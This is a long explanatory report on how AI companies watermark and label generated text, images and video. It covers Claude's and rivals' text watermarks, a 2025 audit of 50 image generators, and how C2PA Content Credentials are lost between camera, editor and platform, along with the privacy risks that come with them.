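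Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that Anthropic traces to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic says the watermark adds no hidden characters, uses no extra tokens, costs the user nothing and contains nothing that could identify a person, an organisation or a conversation. Users have no setting to turn it off.

Anthropic said it marks text worldwide because at launch it had no "durable way to scope it by region", and that it would keep looking at alternatives. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka found this puzzling, because the software adds the watermark while the model is writing, so Europe wouldn't need a separately trained model. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything. Raschka wasn't fully persuaded, and compared the rule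 to holding a drug maker responsible for what an exporter does with its product.

OpenAI later chose to mark ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU, which shows that a company can decide whose text to mark by the user's location. This may not be enough legally, since someone in Brazil can write a text for readers in France. Until a regulator or a court settles the question, Anthropic is following the more cautious reading of the law, and its users outside the EU bear the consequences. In terms of the two-firm example, Anthropic is marking alone for much of the world. The headline of TechRadar's *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers* quotes a prediction of the customer losses that the example would lead one to fear, but it is only one person's forecast.

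Anthropic used the law's transition period to extend the watermark to its older models in stages. An earlier version of its table of supported models lists several, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, without a text watermark, and gives 10 November as the date for finishing some of the work on Amazon's cloud service. In the early December version, all 19 models have the watermark in Anthropic's own products.

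Changing the temperature or a similar setting can weaken the watermark only on Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't say why. In principle, SynthID-Text works at any setting that leaves the model some choice of words, though the pattern is fainter when there is less choice, so the limit may come from the way Anthropic fitted the watermark to its older models. A developer who wanted to avoid the watermark this way would have to use a weaker model.

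Code can carry little of the watermark because a program often has to be exact, and the watermark does nothing where a different token would break it. It can still work where the choice is arbitrary, as in code comments, and Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the program itself. *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mistral leaves source code unmarked altogether, citing European Commission guidelines that exempt it.

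### Does proofreading leave a mark?

The most widespread complaint was that Claude would brand people's own writing as AI-made. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, format or translate a press release could end up with an AI signature on it. The radio host Erick Erickson, who had replaced Grammarly with Claude for proofreading, said his writing would now carry a mark crediting the work to Claude. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, added the legal objection that the AI Act exempts text a model has only proofread, while a newspaper can in some cases publish a fully AI-written article with no label.

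Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. When Claude corrects the punctuation in a paragraph, it has to reproduce the writer's words, so there is almost nothing to mark. The simplified example supports this. If Claude chose 30 of the 1,000 tokens in a text, the expected average score would rise from 0.5000 to 0.5015, a gap of about 0.1 standard errors, which is too small for any detector to pick up. The gap would be about 1.3 standard errors if Claude chose 400 of the tokens, and about 3.2 if it chose all of them.

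So Erickson is probably safe if he asks only for corrections. But "proofread this" can mean anything from moving a comma to rewriting every second sentence, and the user may not notice which the model has done. Anthropic's help article still lists proofreading among the uses that can leave a mark. The watermark also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, as Anthropic says.

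Translation is a clearer problem because Claude chooses every word. The result carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original. If a scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, a detector can't distinguish the translation from a paper that Claude made up.

This is the harm to non-native writers that OpenAI raised in 2024. Anthropic's general answer is that a detected mark shows only that Claude was involved, not who the author is. That is accurate, but writers are still at risk if a teacher or editor doesn't read the mark that way. However, the usual alternative to a watermark is software that judges by style, and Dathathri and colleagues note that it may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often than other people's. A watermark test doesn't depend on style, so non-native writers who don't use AI are better off with watermarks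 than with such software, though those who use AI to translate are worse off.

### Quality, consent and removal

Others object to the watermark regardless of what it can detect. The technology blog Daring Fireball argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that a writing tool must not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and points to Google's experiment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

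When every match in the watermark's tournament has two competitors, each word is as likely, averaged over all possible random numbers, as it would be without the watermark. Matches with more competitors would leave a stronger pattern but favour some words over others, and Google chose not to use them in Gemini. The software also skips the watermark when a four-token context recurs in an answer, since using the same scores twice could push the text into loops.

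Dathathri and colleagues did measure one remaining difference: watermarked answers to the same question are somewhat more alike, because the same context always leads to the same scores. A person reading one answer can't notice this, though someone who asks for fifty slogans might. Watermarking therefore doesn't quite meet Daring Fireball's standard of no effect at all, but there is very little evidence that it makes a single piece of writing worse. There is even less evidence about Claude specifically, since Anthropic has given no figures from its own tests and Google's ratings were for a different model.

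Anthropic has answered the objection that users can't opt out less fully than any other. It says it marks text because of the law, and a watermark that users could switch off would be of little use for checking the texts people most want to pass off as their own. But this doesn't explain why users outside the EU can't switch it off, and on that point Anthropic says only that it lacks a way to limit the watermark by region. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, people have already been sharing ways to remove the watermark, and providers have to forbid removal in their terms of service.

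### Who can read the marks

When Etzioni wrote his column, nobody outside Anthropic could read the mark it was putting into text. The company has since opened a detector in private preview. Eligible groups, which must apply through a form, include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, law enforcement, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Ordinary users can't test their own text before they hand it in, even though an educational organisation might test it.

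Companies have a reason to be careful about who can use their watermark detectors. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 2,000 came from a watermarked chatbot, with a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 1,600 of the AI-written essays and 80 of the 8,000 others, so about one flagged student in 21 will have done nothing wrong. That proportion rises if the essays are short or fewer of them are AI-written. OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives when it limited its own detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Etzioni complained that Anthropic had published neither a false-positive rate nor a minimum text length, and without them a university can't make this calculation for Claude.

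The watermark also stays in the text even if the rules on who may read it change. Etzioni points out that an essay a first-year student hands in this autumn will still be marked when someone later gets a tool to check it.

### What the other companies do now

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex would begin marking text for eligible users in the EU within weeks, on both free and paid plans. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company ties this plan to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Elsewhere the default stays the same because OpenAI wants "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as Rijo quotes it. Developers who use the models through the API, which lets other software connect to them, can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain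 as open source.

Mistral followed on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that the company's chat app, Vibe, marks output by default, while customers of its API and its developer platform, Studio, have to opt in. Cornelißen describes the marking in Vibe as permanent. Williams's *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (2026) says that business customers can switch marking on for a whole organisation and developers can request it for a single call. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Mistral launched its marking with a detection service and a public verification page.

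Meta's position is less clear. It signed the marking section of the code, and its researchers have published a text watermark and the software for it, but users can't tell from this whether replies from Meta's assistant are watermarked.

| Company | People using the chatbot | Developers building on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | On in Gemini since 2024 | Can add the open-source version to their own models |
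| Anthropic | Locked on, worldwide | Locked on, but unreliable on six older models at some settings |
| OpenAI | On for eligible users in the EU, absent elsewhere | Off with an opt-in, worldwide |
| Mistral | On in Vibe | Off with an opt-in |
| Meta | Unclear | Research software available |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral chose three different defaults in response to the same law. The difference matters most for text generated through their APIs. A great deal of AI text reaches readers through other companies' products, such as customer-service bots and marketing tools, and it often carries a watermark only if a developer has turned on a setting. If developers leave defaults alone as often as other people do, most text from OpenAI's and Mistral's APIs will stay unmarked, while most of Claude's will be marked.

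Each text watermark also needs its own detector, so Claude's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. In a May 2026 study of text-marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) listed interoperability (a single way to detect marks from any provider) among five requirements, and judged the existing techniques promising but unfinished. Without a common detector, anyone who wants to check a text thoroughly has to run it through several, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Four detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts would together flag nearly 4% of them.

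## Which image and video generators mark their output, and who can remove the mark?

Text watermarks are hidden, but images and videos can also carry a visible label. Most large generators also add a machine-readable mark, either a watermark or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the image or video). Content Credentials are a signed kind of metadata. Companies seldom let users turn off the machine-readable mark, but many omit the visible label, make it optional or remove it for paying customers.

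This is probably because a machine-readable mark doesn't noticeably change the picture, and the company may have its own use for it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that many firms that add one also run a search engine or a social network. Such firms want to recognise AI-made images, partly because training new models on AI output can make the models worse.

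Visible labels are a nuisance to users. One poster on Google's developer forum complained in *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind* that the Gemini logo made videos from Google's Omni video model useless for anything "from an instagram post to a feature film". Another thread, *Regression*, reports that when users turned a labelled picture into a video in Flow, Google's film-making tool, the software treated the logo as an object in the scene, so it moved or became distorted from frame to frame.

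### What six companies do by default

| Company | Machine-readable mark | Visible label by default | Removing the visible label | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini app) | SynthID and Content Credentials, locked on | Yes | Free, except where the law requires a label | August 2026 |
| OpenAI (images) | SynthID and Content Credentials, no opt-out documented | No, only on request | Nothing to remove | August 2026 |
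| Meta | Watermark and metadata, no opt-out documented | Yes, on photorealistic images | No opt-out documented | June 2026 |
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | Yes | No opt-out recorded | 2025 |
| Midjourney | Metadata | No | Nothing to remove | 2025 |
| xAI (Grok) | Content Credentials | No | Nothing to remove | August 2026 |

Google has changed its rule for visible labels twice. Until mid-2025 it marked videos from its Veo model only with SynthID. It then added a small visible label in the lower right corner, except on videos that subscribers to its $249.99-a-month Ultra plan made in Flow (Business Today, 2025). Google's *Flow Help Centre* confirmed that videos from the cheaper Pro plan would have the label.

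Google did the same with pictures from its Nano Banana Pro model. According to HotHardware's *Google Unveils Nano Banana Pro AI Model*, free users and subscribers to the standard $20 plan got the label, while Ultra subscribers could avoid it. Google said this was because professionals need a "clean visual canvas", as quoted in eWeek's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro*. But Google labelled all pictures from Remix, a feature that redraws photos in styles such as comic book or 3D animation, even for Ultra subscribers.

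In March 2026 some Ultra subscribers found the label on their Veo videos anyway. PiunikaWeb (2026) relays an explanation from a support forum that Google was merging several creative tools into one system, which sometimes failed to recognise an Ultra account and then added the label. If so, the software labelled videos unless it could confirm that the user had paid for the exemption.

In August 2026, Google let users in most countries remove the sparkle watermark from images, videos and music for free. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, had asked users for their biggest complaints, and removing the watermark was among the ten most popular requests, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). Woodward described the setting as a balance "between creative control and safety" in a post quoted in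 Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*.

The underlying SynthID watermark has been far more stable. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says the company had put the watermark on more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it let people check images in the app.

OpenAI first marked its images with Content Credentials and added SynthID in May 2026, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026). Images generated through its API also carry both marks, but OpenAI leaves its text watermark off there. OpenAI lists no mark for video, and its public checker accepts only images, audio files and PDFs.

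There is less evidence about the other companies. Meta's visible label appears only on photorealistic images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of the technology and the policy debate. Rijsbosch and colleagues write that Meta reports using an invisible watermark but hasn't shared the model needed to detect it, so outsiders can't verify the claim. They tested Firefly and Midjourney themselves in 2025, and either company may have changed its practice since.

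xAI used ordinary metadata when they tested it. By August 2026 its Grok images had Content Credentials but still no visible label, according to Roboin's *No external tools needed* (2026). Earlier in 2026, xAI had restricted image and video generation to paying subscribers, as reported in LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*. While that restriction lasts, xAI has no free users to whom it could sell the removal of a label.

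### What it means to sell an unlabelled picture

Smaller companies also charge for removal. Venice, an AI service with an image generator, lets Pro subscribers switch off its visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 generators and found that three put a label only on images from the free version.

A company can charge for removing a label only if users would rather not have it, so a company that charges this fee must see the label as a drawback for them. Economists use the term "damaged good" for a product that a seller deliberately makes worse for customers who pay less, such as a slower version of a printer that costs no less to make.

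Charging users to remove the label gives the company an incentive to make it annoying, while an ideal disclosure would be obvious to viewers and cause users no trouble. Suppose a generator has 1,000 free users, and 50 of them pay $10 a month just to remove the label. If the company switches to a label that informs viewers just as well but doesn't bother the people who make the pictures, it loses that $500 a month.

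The label may also be an advertisement, since it is often the company's logo. Free users would then be spreading the brand in exchange for the service, instead of paying for it as subscribers do. The label is still a drawback for the user, but advertising gives the company more reason to keep it on free pictures. Google's plan doesn't show which motive applies or how much removal is worth, because Ultra included much besides unlabelled output, and few people would have paid $250 a month just to remove the label.

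When a generator offers unlabeled pictures only to subscribers, the share of pictures without a label can be much larger than the share of users who pay, because subscribers probably make more pictures each than free users. Subscribers are also more likely to be professionals, whose work reaches more people.

Charging a fee to remove a corner label probably does little to make unlabelled fakes more expensive, because someone with bad intentions can crop the label out for free. The fee falls mainly on people who want a clean file and are willing to pay for it.

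Competition makes such a fee hard to maintain. ChatGPT and Grok were already producing pictures without a visible label, which Roboin notes made Gemini an exception among the major services. A Gemini user who disliked the sparkle could switch to ChatGPT instead of paying for Ultra. Google faces less pressure to drop the machine-readable mark, since users can't see it and Google's largest rivals add one too.

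### The 2025 audit of 50 generators

The best evidence on the wider market is an audit that Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out before the European marking duty applied. They chose ten companies that run their own models, 15 services built on other companies' models, ten systems on Hugging Face (a site for sharing and trying out AI models), and 15 apps that don't disclose which model they use. They found most of these by searching Google and Apple's App Store.

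They made at least two images with each system at its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then inspected each file's metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read the company's documentation and any public code.

| Kind of generator | Systems tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
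|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Services built on another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Systems on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't disclose their model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% includes five systems that marked only some of their images. The 14 that marked all of them are 28% of the sample. Six of the 19 relied on ordinary metadata alone, which is easy to remove. Of the nine systems with a visible label, four always added it, three added it only in the free version, and two left it to the user. The labels applied to every kind of image, although the EU's AI Act requires a visible disclosure only for deepfakes.

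Eight systems had an invisible watermark, but only Google and Stability AI, the British company behind the Stable Diffusion models, had documented theirs. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the other six with the detector for an open-source watermarking library. The makers of those apps may have intended to mark their images, or they may have reused code that adds a watermark by default and never noticed.

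The audit could have missed some marks. Its tools recognised only two kinds of invisible watermark, and a few systems had no download button, so metadata may have been lost when the researchers saved the image another way.

The audit also counts systems, not images, so an obscure phone app has as much weight as ChatGPT. If the ten companies with their own models made 90% of all images and the other 40 systems made the rest, with equal shares within each group, about 75% of images would have come from systems that mark them (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 27.5%). The 90% is invented, but a concentrated market would make marking more common than the audit's headline figure. The same calculation for visible labels gives only about 20%, because few of the large companies used them.

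Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that large companies leave out visible labels because users dislike them, not because labels are expensive or difficult to add. They also doubt that a label customers can pay to remove would satisfy the AI Act.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. After the model makes a picture, a separate program in the code that comes with it usually adds the watermark by slightly changing the pixels. The person running the code controls that step, so the company that releases the model can turn watermarking on by default but can't enforce it.

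Some of the popular models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, come with a step that marks their output using the same open-source watermarking library. Anyone can download the library's detector, but outsiders can't check for Meta's watermark.

The images people make often lack these marks. In the 2025 audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues found the watermark in images from DreamStudio, Stability AI's own web tool. They found none in images from three Stable Diffusion models run through Hugging Face's built-in test panels, from two FLUX models, or from many of the apps and services built on the two companies' models. Their tests can't show whether someone deliberately turned the watermark off or the software never included it.

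The default for open-weight models is hard to describe because it depends on the software used to run them. The developer's own code may add a mark by default, but other software that runs the same model has its own default, which may be no mark. A programmer who builds an app with software that doesn't add one would have to add marking on purpose.

Rijsbosch and colleagues want developers to build the mark into the model, so that people who run it would have to opt out of marking instead of opting in. This might work well because the market is concentrated. Among the audited systems whose providers named someone else's model, almost all used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, so a change by those two companies could reach many apps.

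How well a watermark works depends on which part of the system adds it. Diffusion models make a picture by starting with random noise and refining it step by step. One method hides a pattern in the starting noise, and a detector can later recover that pattern from the finished image. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but with a downloaded model the user's software supplies the noise, so the user can leave the pattern out. Meta has helped to develop a method that trains the model itself to produce marked images, which leaves no separate step to omit. People can still retrain a downloaded model, so this method makes the mark harder, but not impossible, to remove.

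### Has anyone repeated the audit?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 audit in full since the European duty began. The closest equivalent is from 2026, when Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the detection tools that some new laws require AI companies to offer. The test covered general AI companies, the video avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno, and TikTok.

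Indicator ran 243 tests. Seven providers didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector, and among the rest, only one detector recognised all the images from its own company's generator. A missed image can mean that the generator left out the mark or that the detector failed to read it, so these results can't be used to update the 38% figure.

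## How far have Content Credentials spread, and at which step are they lost?

Several large image generators and some cameras now put Content Credentials in their pictures. Claims about how far the standard has spread vary widely because some are based on the number of organisations that have joined, others on the number of products that can write or read a credential, and a few on the number of files that still have one when a reader opens them.

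### Members, products and published pictures

The largest numbers are membership counts. C2PA has a few hundred members, but the Content Authenticity Initiative, a wider group that Adobe started to promote the standard, has thousands. According to the Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025), it reached 4,000 members in late 2024 and 5,000 eight months later. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure looks very much like the Initiative's next membership milestone. If so, many of the 6,000 probably support the standard without having built anything that uses it.

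C2PA membership is also a poor guide to whether a company uses the standard. A company can use it without joining, as a BBC specialist told Pennington (2025). Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but pictures from its image generator did not seem to have Content Credentials when Indicator tested it in March 2026.

Lists of products are better evidence. In 2025 C2PA began a conformance programme, which checks that a product creates and reads credentials correctly and meets security requirements. C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* covers a wider set of products and puts a tick beside the certified ones. But a certified camera may ship with signing switched off, and these lists don't show how many people have switched it on.

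The best count of credentials that reach readers comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Every month its crawler inspects the main picture in up to 20 recent articles from each news site it visits. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of the 7,350 images analysed on 1 November 2026, or about 40, had a C2PA record. The images came from 477 publishers in 122 countries.

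The share of pictures with Content Credentials rose from 0.09% in May to 0.22% in July, but the earliest runs covered fewer publishers, and with numbers this small a handful of sites can change the result. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes the 15 pictures with credentials that the July run found among 6,845. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. The other four were on IPTC's own website and signed by IPTC. No camera maker or news publisher had signed any of the 15. The credentials that reached readers of news sites in July therefore came mostly from image generators and design software.

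### Cameras and phones

A photograph can first receive a credential when it is taken. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The fullest list of camera settings is on imgkey (2026), a website with no named author, so the rows below about Leica, Sony, Canon, Nikon and Fujifilm are less certain than the other two.

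| Device | Signing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | On by default for every JPEG from its own camera app |
| Leica M11-P | On by default |
| Sony α1, α7R V and α9 III | Available, but it varies by model |
| Canon EOS R5 Mark II | Off with an opt-in |
| Nikon Z6 III | Available with corrected firmware |
| Fujifilm GFX series | In a test programme |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Off with an opt-in, and with Apple's own system instead of C2PA |

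Samsung had already added support to its Galaxy S25 phones in January 2025, but the Pixel 10 is probably the most important addition because it is a mass-market phone that signs photographs automatically. Google (2025) announced credentials for its camera app and Google Photos. Particle News' *Pixel 10 Embeds C2PA Content Credentials to Prove Photos’ Origins* reports that every JPEG from the camera gets a credential, and that Google Photos then adds a record of any edits, whether or not they used AI. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes the phone as the first device to reach the conformance programme's highest security level.

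Most camera makers were more hesitant. PetaPixel asked every manufacturer why for *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), and found many in a "wait and see" mode, waiting for news publications to act first. Publishers have little reason to rebuild their systems while few of the photographs they receive are signed. A default like Google's can end this standoff because it produces signed pictures whether or not anyone is ready to use them.

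Signing in the camera can also fail. Nikon added it to the Z6 III in 2024 and suspended it in mid-2025 because of a firmware flaw, according to imgkey. C2PA's list of trusted signers then showed the affected certificates as untrusted until Nikon fixed the problem. So a photograph can pass the check one month and fail it the next with no change to the file.

Apple, whose absence had long been the most noticeable, announced its own system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) says that photographers have to turn on a mode called Reference before taking the picture. The mode isn't available in China, and at launch people in the EU could view these pictures but couldn't take them on iPhones. Apple also plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most images that people edit on its devices, in an update later in 2026.

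Apple's security engineers explained the design six days later (Apple, 2026). They object that C2PA attaches its record after capture and then certifies the history of edits, so a failure at any point in the chain can corrupt the record without the viewer noticing. In Reference mode, the camera sensor signs the pixels before the phone's operating system can alter them. Apple's servers then turn this data into a viewable picture, using a process meant to prevent even Apple from seeing it. The phone also collects a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes and another just after the photograph, which proves that the picture was taken between the last two.

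The result is a second picture that nobody can edit, which a viewer compares with the published one. This avoids relying on every editor in the chain, but it loses the record of what each editor did. It also can't show that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a screen that shows a fake, as developers pointed out in discussions covered by InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

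Even so, people who had campaigned for such a feature were pleased. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS argued more than a decade ago for a "proof mode" on every camera, and talked to Apple about it around 2016. But Apple's version is on only two expensive phones. It is also off until the photographer thinks to use it, and people often don't know a photograph will matter until after they have taken it.

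### Editing programs, newsrooms and delivery networks

Adobe embeds credentials in Creative Cloud, its collection of editing programs, and its video editor Premiere supports the standard. Newsrooms often use more specialised software. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a column about a media provenance summit held in Tokyo that October, reports that editing tools made for news generally don't support credentials. In 2025, Sony sold the first camcorder that signs its footage, but a signed recording has to pass through an editing program, a storage system, a video server and an encoder before it reaches a viewer, and any of them can lose the credentials.

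The column's list of tasks for broadcasters includes measuring the "survival rate" of credentials as a file moves through the organisation. This is sensible, because a newsroom could buy signing cameras for all its photographers and never notice that its own publishing system deletes the credentials.

A broadcaster can avoid most of these steps by signing the finished programme. France Télévisions has done this with its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and the IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to sign its daily output routinely. The signed files are on a special page of the broadcaster's website. The signature proves who published the bulletin, but not where each piece of footage came from. People who watch on an ordinary television don't see the credential.

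Publishers often deliver pictures through a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a website's files on servers around the world and sends each visitor a version that suits their screen. Making that version can break or remove the credential. Cloudflare, one of the largest networks, has an option to preserve credentials, but the website's owner has to turn it on, according to *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog. One of the 15 pictures in the IPTC's July run had a credential that no longer matched the image, which the IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network compresses the file again.

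The IPTC can't usually tell whether a network removed a credential or the picture never had one. Older photo metadata, such as the photographer's name and the caption, gives a clue, because news agencies have been adding it for decades. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata in September 2026. A 2018 study by the company IMATAG found 80% in a somewhat different sample. If publishers' systems treat credentials the same way, most signed photographs would lose theirs even if every camera signed by default.

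Some publishers now keep credit information on most of their pictures. IMATAG found none on USA Today's pictures in 2019, but the IPTC now finds it on 95% of the ones it samples, and Les Echos in France rose from 6% to 80%. The Washington Post fell from 31% to zero. Between the IPTC's first four runs, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none. Metadata seems easy to lose, perhaps because publishers change their image software to speed up their websites without checking what else the change does.

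### What happened when testers uploaded marked files

Social networks handle far more AI pictures than news sites do. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description that viewers have to click to see. The label read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

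A single video is a very small sample, but the test measured something that larger audits don't. Platforms decide separately whether to show a label and whether to keep the credential, so a platform can read the credential when the file arrives, use it to add its own label, and then delete it. Viewers then have to trust the platform's label, and anyone who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere passes on an unmarked copy.

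In autumn 2025 Indicator tested how well platforms label AI-made content by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

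The IPTC, in its commentary on the second audit|IPTC

Many of the remaining failures have been traced to a mismatch between what generators write and what platforms read. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA record to state that AI made a picture. Meta uses the same vocabulary but puts the statement in an ordinary metadata field, which a platform can read without supporting C2PA.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
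|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's ordinary field |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's field, but not Google's more complex records |
| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's files, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | The ordinary field, but apparently not C2PA records |

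LinkedIn and Pinterest probably have the same score because each recognised files from two of the three companies. The IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. If Meta had done so, LinkedIn could in principle have labelled everything in the test without changing its own software.

Indicator found that the result also depended on the device used for the upload. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users. These platforms have already done the technical work and only have to decide what to display.

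TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) says the platform has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, but this total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators add themselves. Comparing it with Indicator's one-in-three figure would require knowing how many of the labels came from credentials and how much AI content had no label.

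### Which link is worth fixing?

An invented example shows how losses add up. Suppose people make 1,000 AI pictures, and their tools put a credential in 90% of them. Editing programs keep the credential in 70% of those, platforms recognise it on upload in 30% of what is left, and they show a label on half of the pictures where they recognised it:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0945

So of 1,000 pictures, 900 start with a credential, 630 still have it after editing, platforms recognise it in 189, and about 95 reach a reader with a label. Each step loses only some of the credentials.

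The next table shows what happens if one step becomes perfect and the others stay the same.

| Step that becomes perfect | Pictures that reach the reader labelled |
|---|---|
| None | 9.45% |
| Every tool marks its pictures | 10.5% |
| Every editor keeps the credential | 13.5% |
| Every platform recognises it on upload | 31.5% |
| Every platform shows a label when it recognises one | 18.9% |

Persuading the last few generators to mark their output would raise the final share by about one percentage point, while completely fixing the upload step would raise it by 22. Even improving the upload step from 30% to 40% would increase the final share by a third, whereas improving marking from 90% to 100% would increase it by only a ninth. The weakest step is the best one to work on, unless it is much harder to fix than the others.

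The platform controls both of the last two steps, recognising the credential and showing a label. If platforms always did both, 63% of the pictures would reach readers labelled. Watermarks could also help because they often survive when a platform discards metadata. If watermarks let platforms recognise half of the pictures they now miss, the share recognised at upload would rise from 30% to 65%, and the share reaching readers labelled would rise to about 20%.

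The example's invented figures are more pessimistic than the audit results. Indicator posted its files without editing them first, so its 33% should be compared with the example's 13.5% (0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50). On LinkedIn in March 2026, the weakest step was marking, because Meta's credentials were missing. The step most worth fixing therefore differs between platforms and will change as companies improve.

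AI pictures mainly lose their credentials on platforms, but photographs probably lack them mainly because most camera makers leave signing turned off or don't offer it. If only 2% of the photographs people share had a credential at capture, editing programs and platforms could label no more than 2% of them, even if they preserved every credential.

### Can a credential expose the person who made the file?

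Turning everything on by default would also create privacy risks. A 2026 WITNESS report on C2PA, which Masnick (2026) quotes at length, describes a fictional documentary filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches those details to the credentials of every file she exports. She has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could turn this off. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file contains her name.

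The filmmaker has not used AI, and like most people, she has left her settings unchanged. A default that would be useful for labelling AI pictures can therefore be dangerous when it attaches a person's identity. The story is hypothetical, but each step is plausible.

WITNESS also warns about less obvious risks. A photographer who leaves out their name may still be identifiable from the times, places and devices recorded across months of published pictures. Checking a credential can create a record of who looked at the file. Without any change to the standard, a government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry a credential.

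Under the standard, including identity is optional. According to the World Privacy Forum, a research group, the specifications allow people to remove some sensitive details and call on products to let creators opt in. But the group points out that a product can override this guidance, as happens in the filmmaker's case. The standard's developers know about the danger, since their own study of possible harms mentions loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech.

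Some designs make it harder to link pictures to each other. The Pixel 10 signs each photo with a one-time key, so the signatures don't reveal that two photos came from the same phone. Apple says outsiders can't tell whether any two of its reference images came from the same device, though critics in the discussions InfoQ covered noted that this guarantee depends on Apple's cloud. Neither design would help the filmmaker, because her software adds her name separately. Software makers could protect her by leaving out her identity unless she asks to include it, while still recording by default which program and AI tools made the file.

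Opting out has its own price, however. The Forum's full report|World Privacy Forum

 warns that a missing credential can itself make people trust a file less. This hardly matters while about one news picture in 200 has one. If most cameras signed by default, an anonymous source's unsigned clip might look suspicious for the very reason that the source had been careful.

### Do viewers notice and use the labels?

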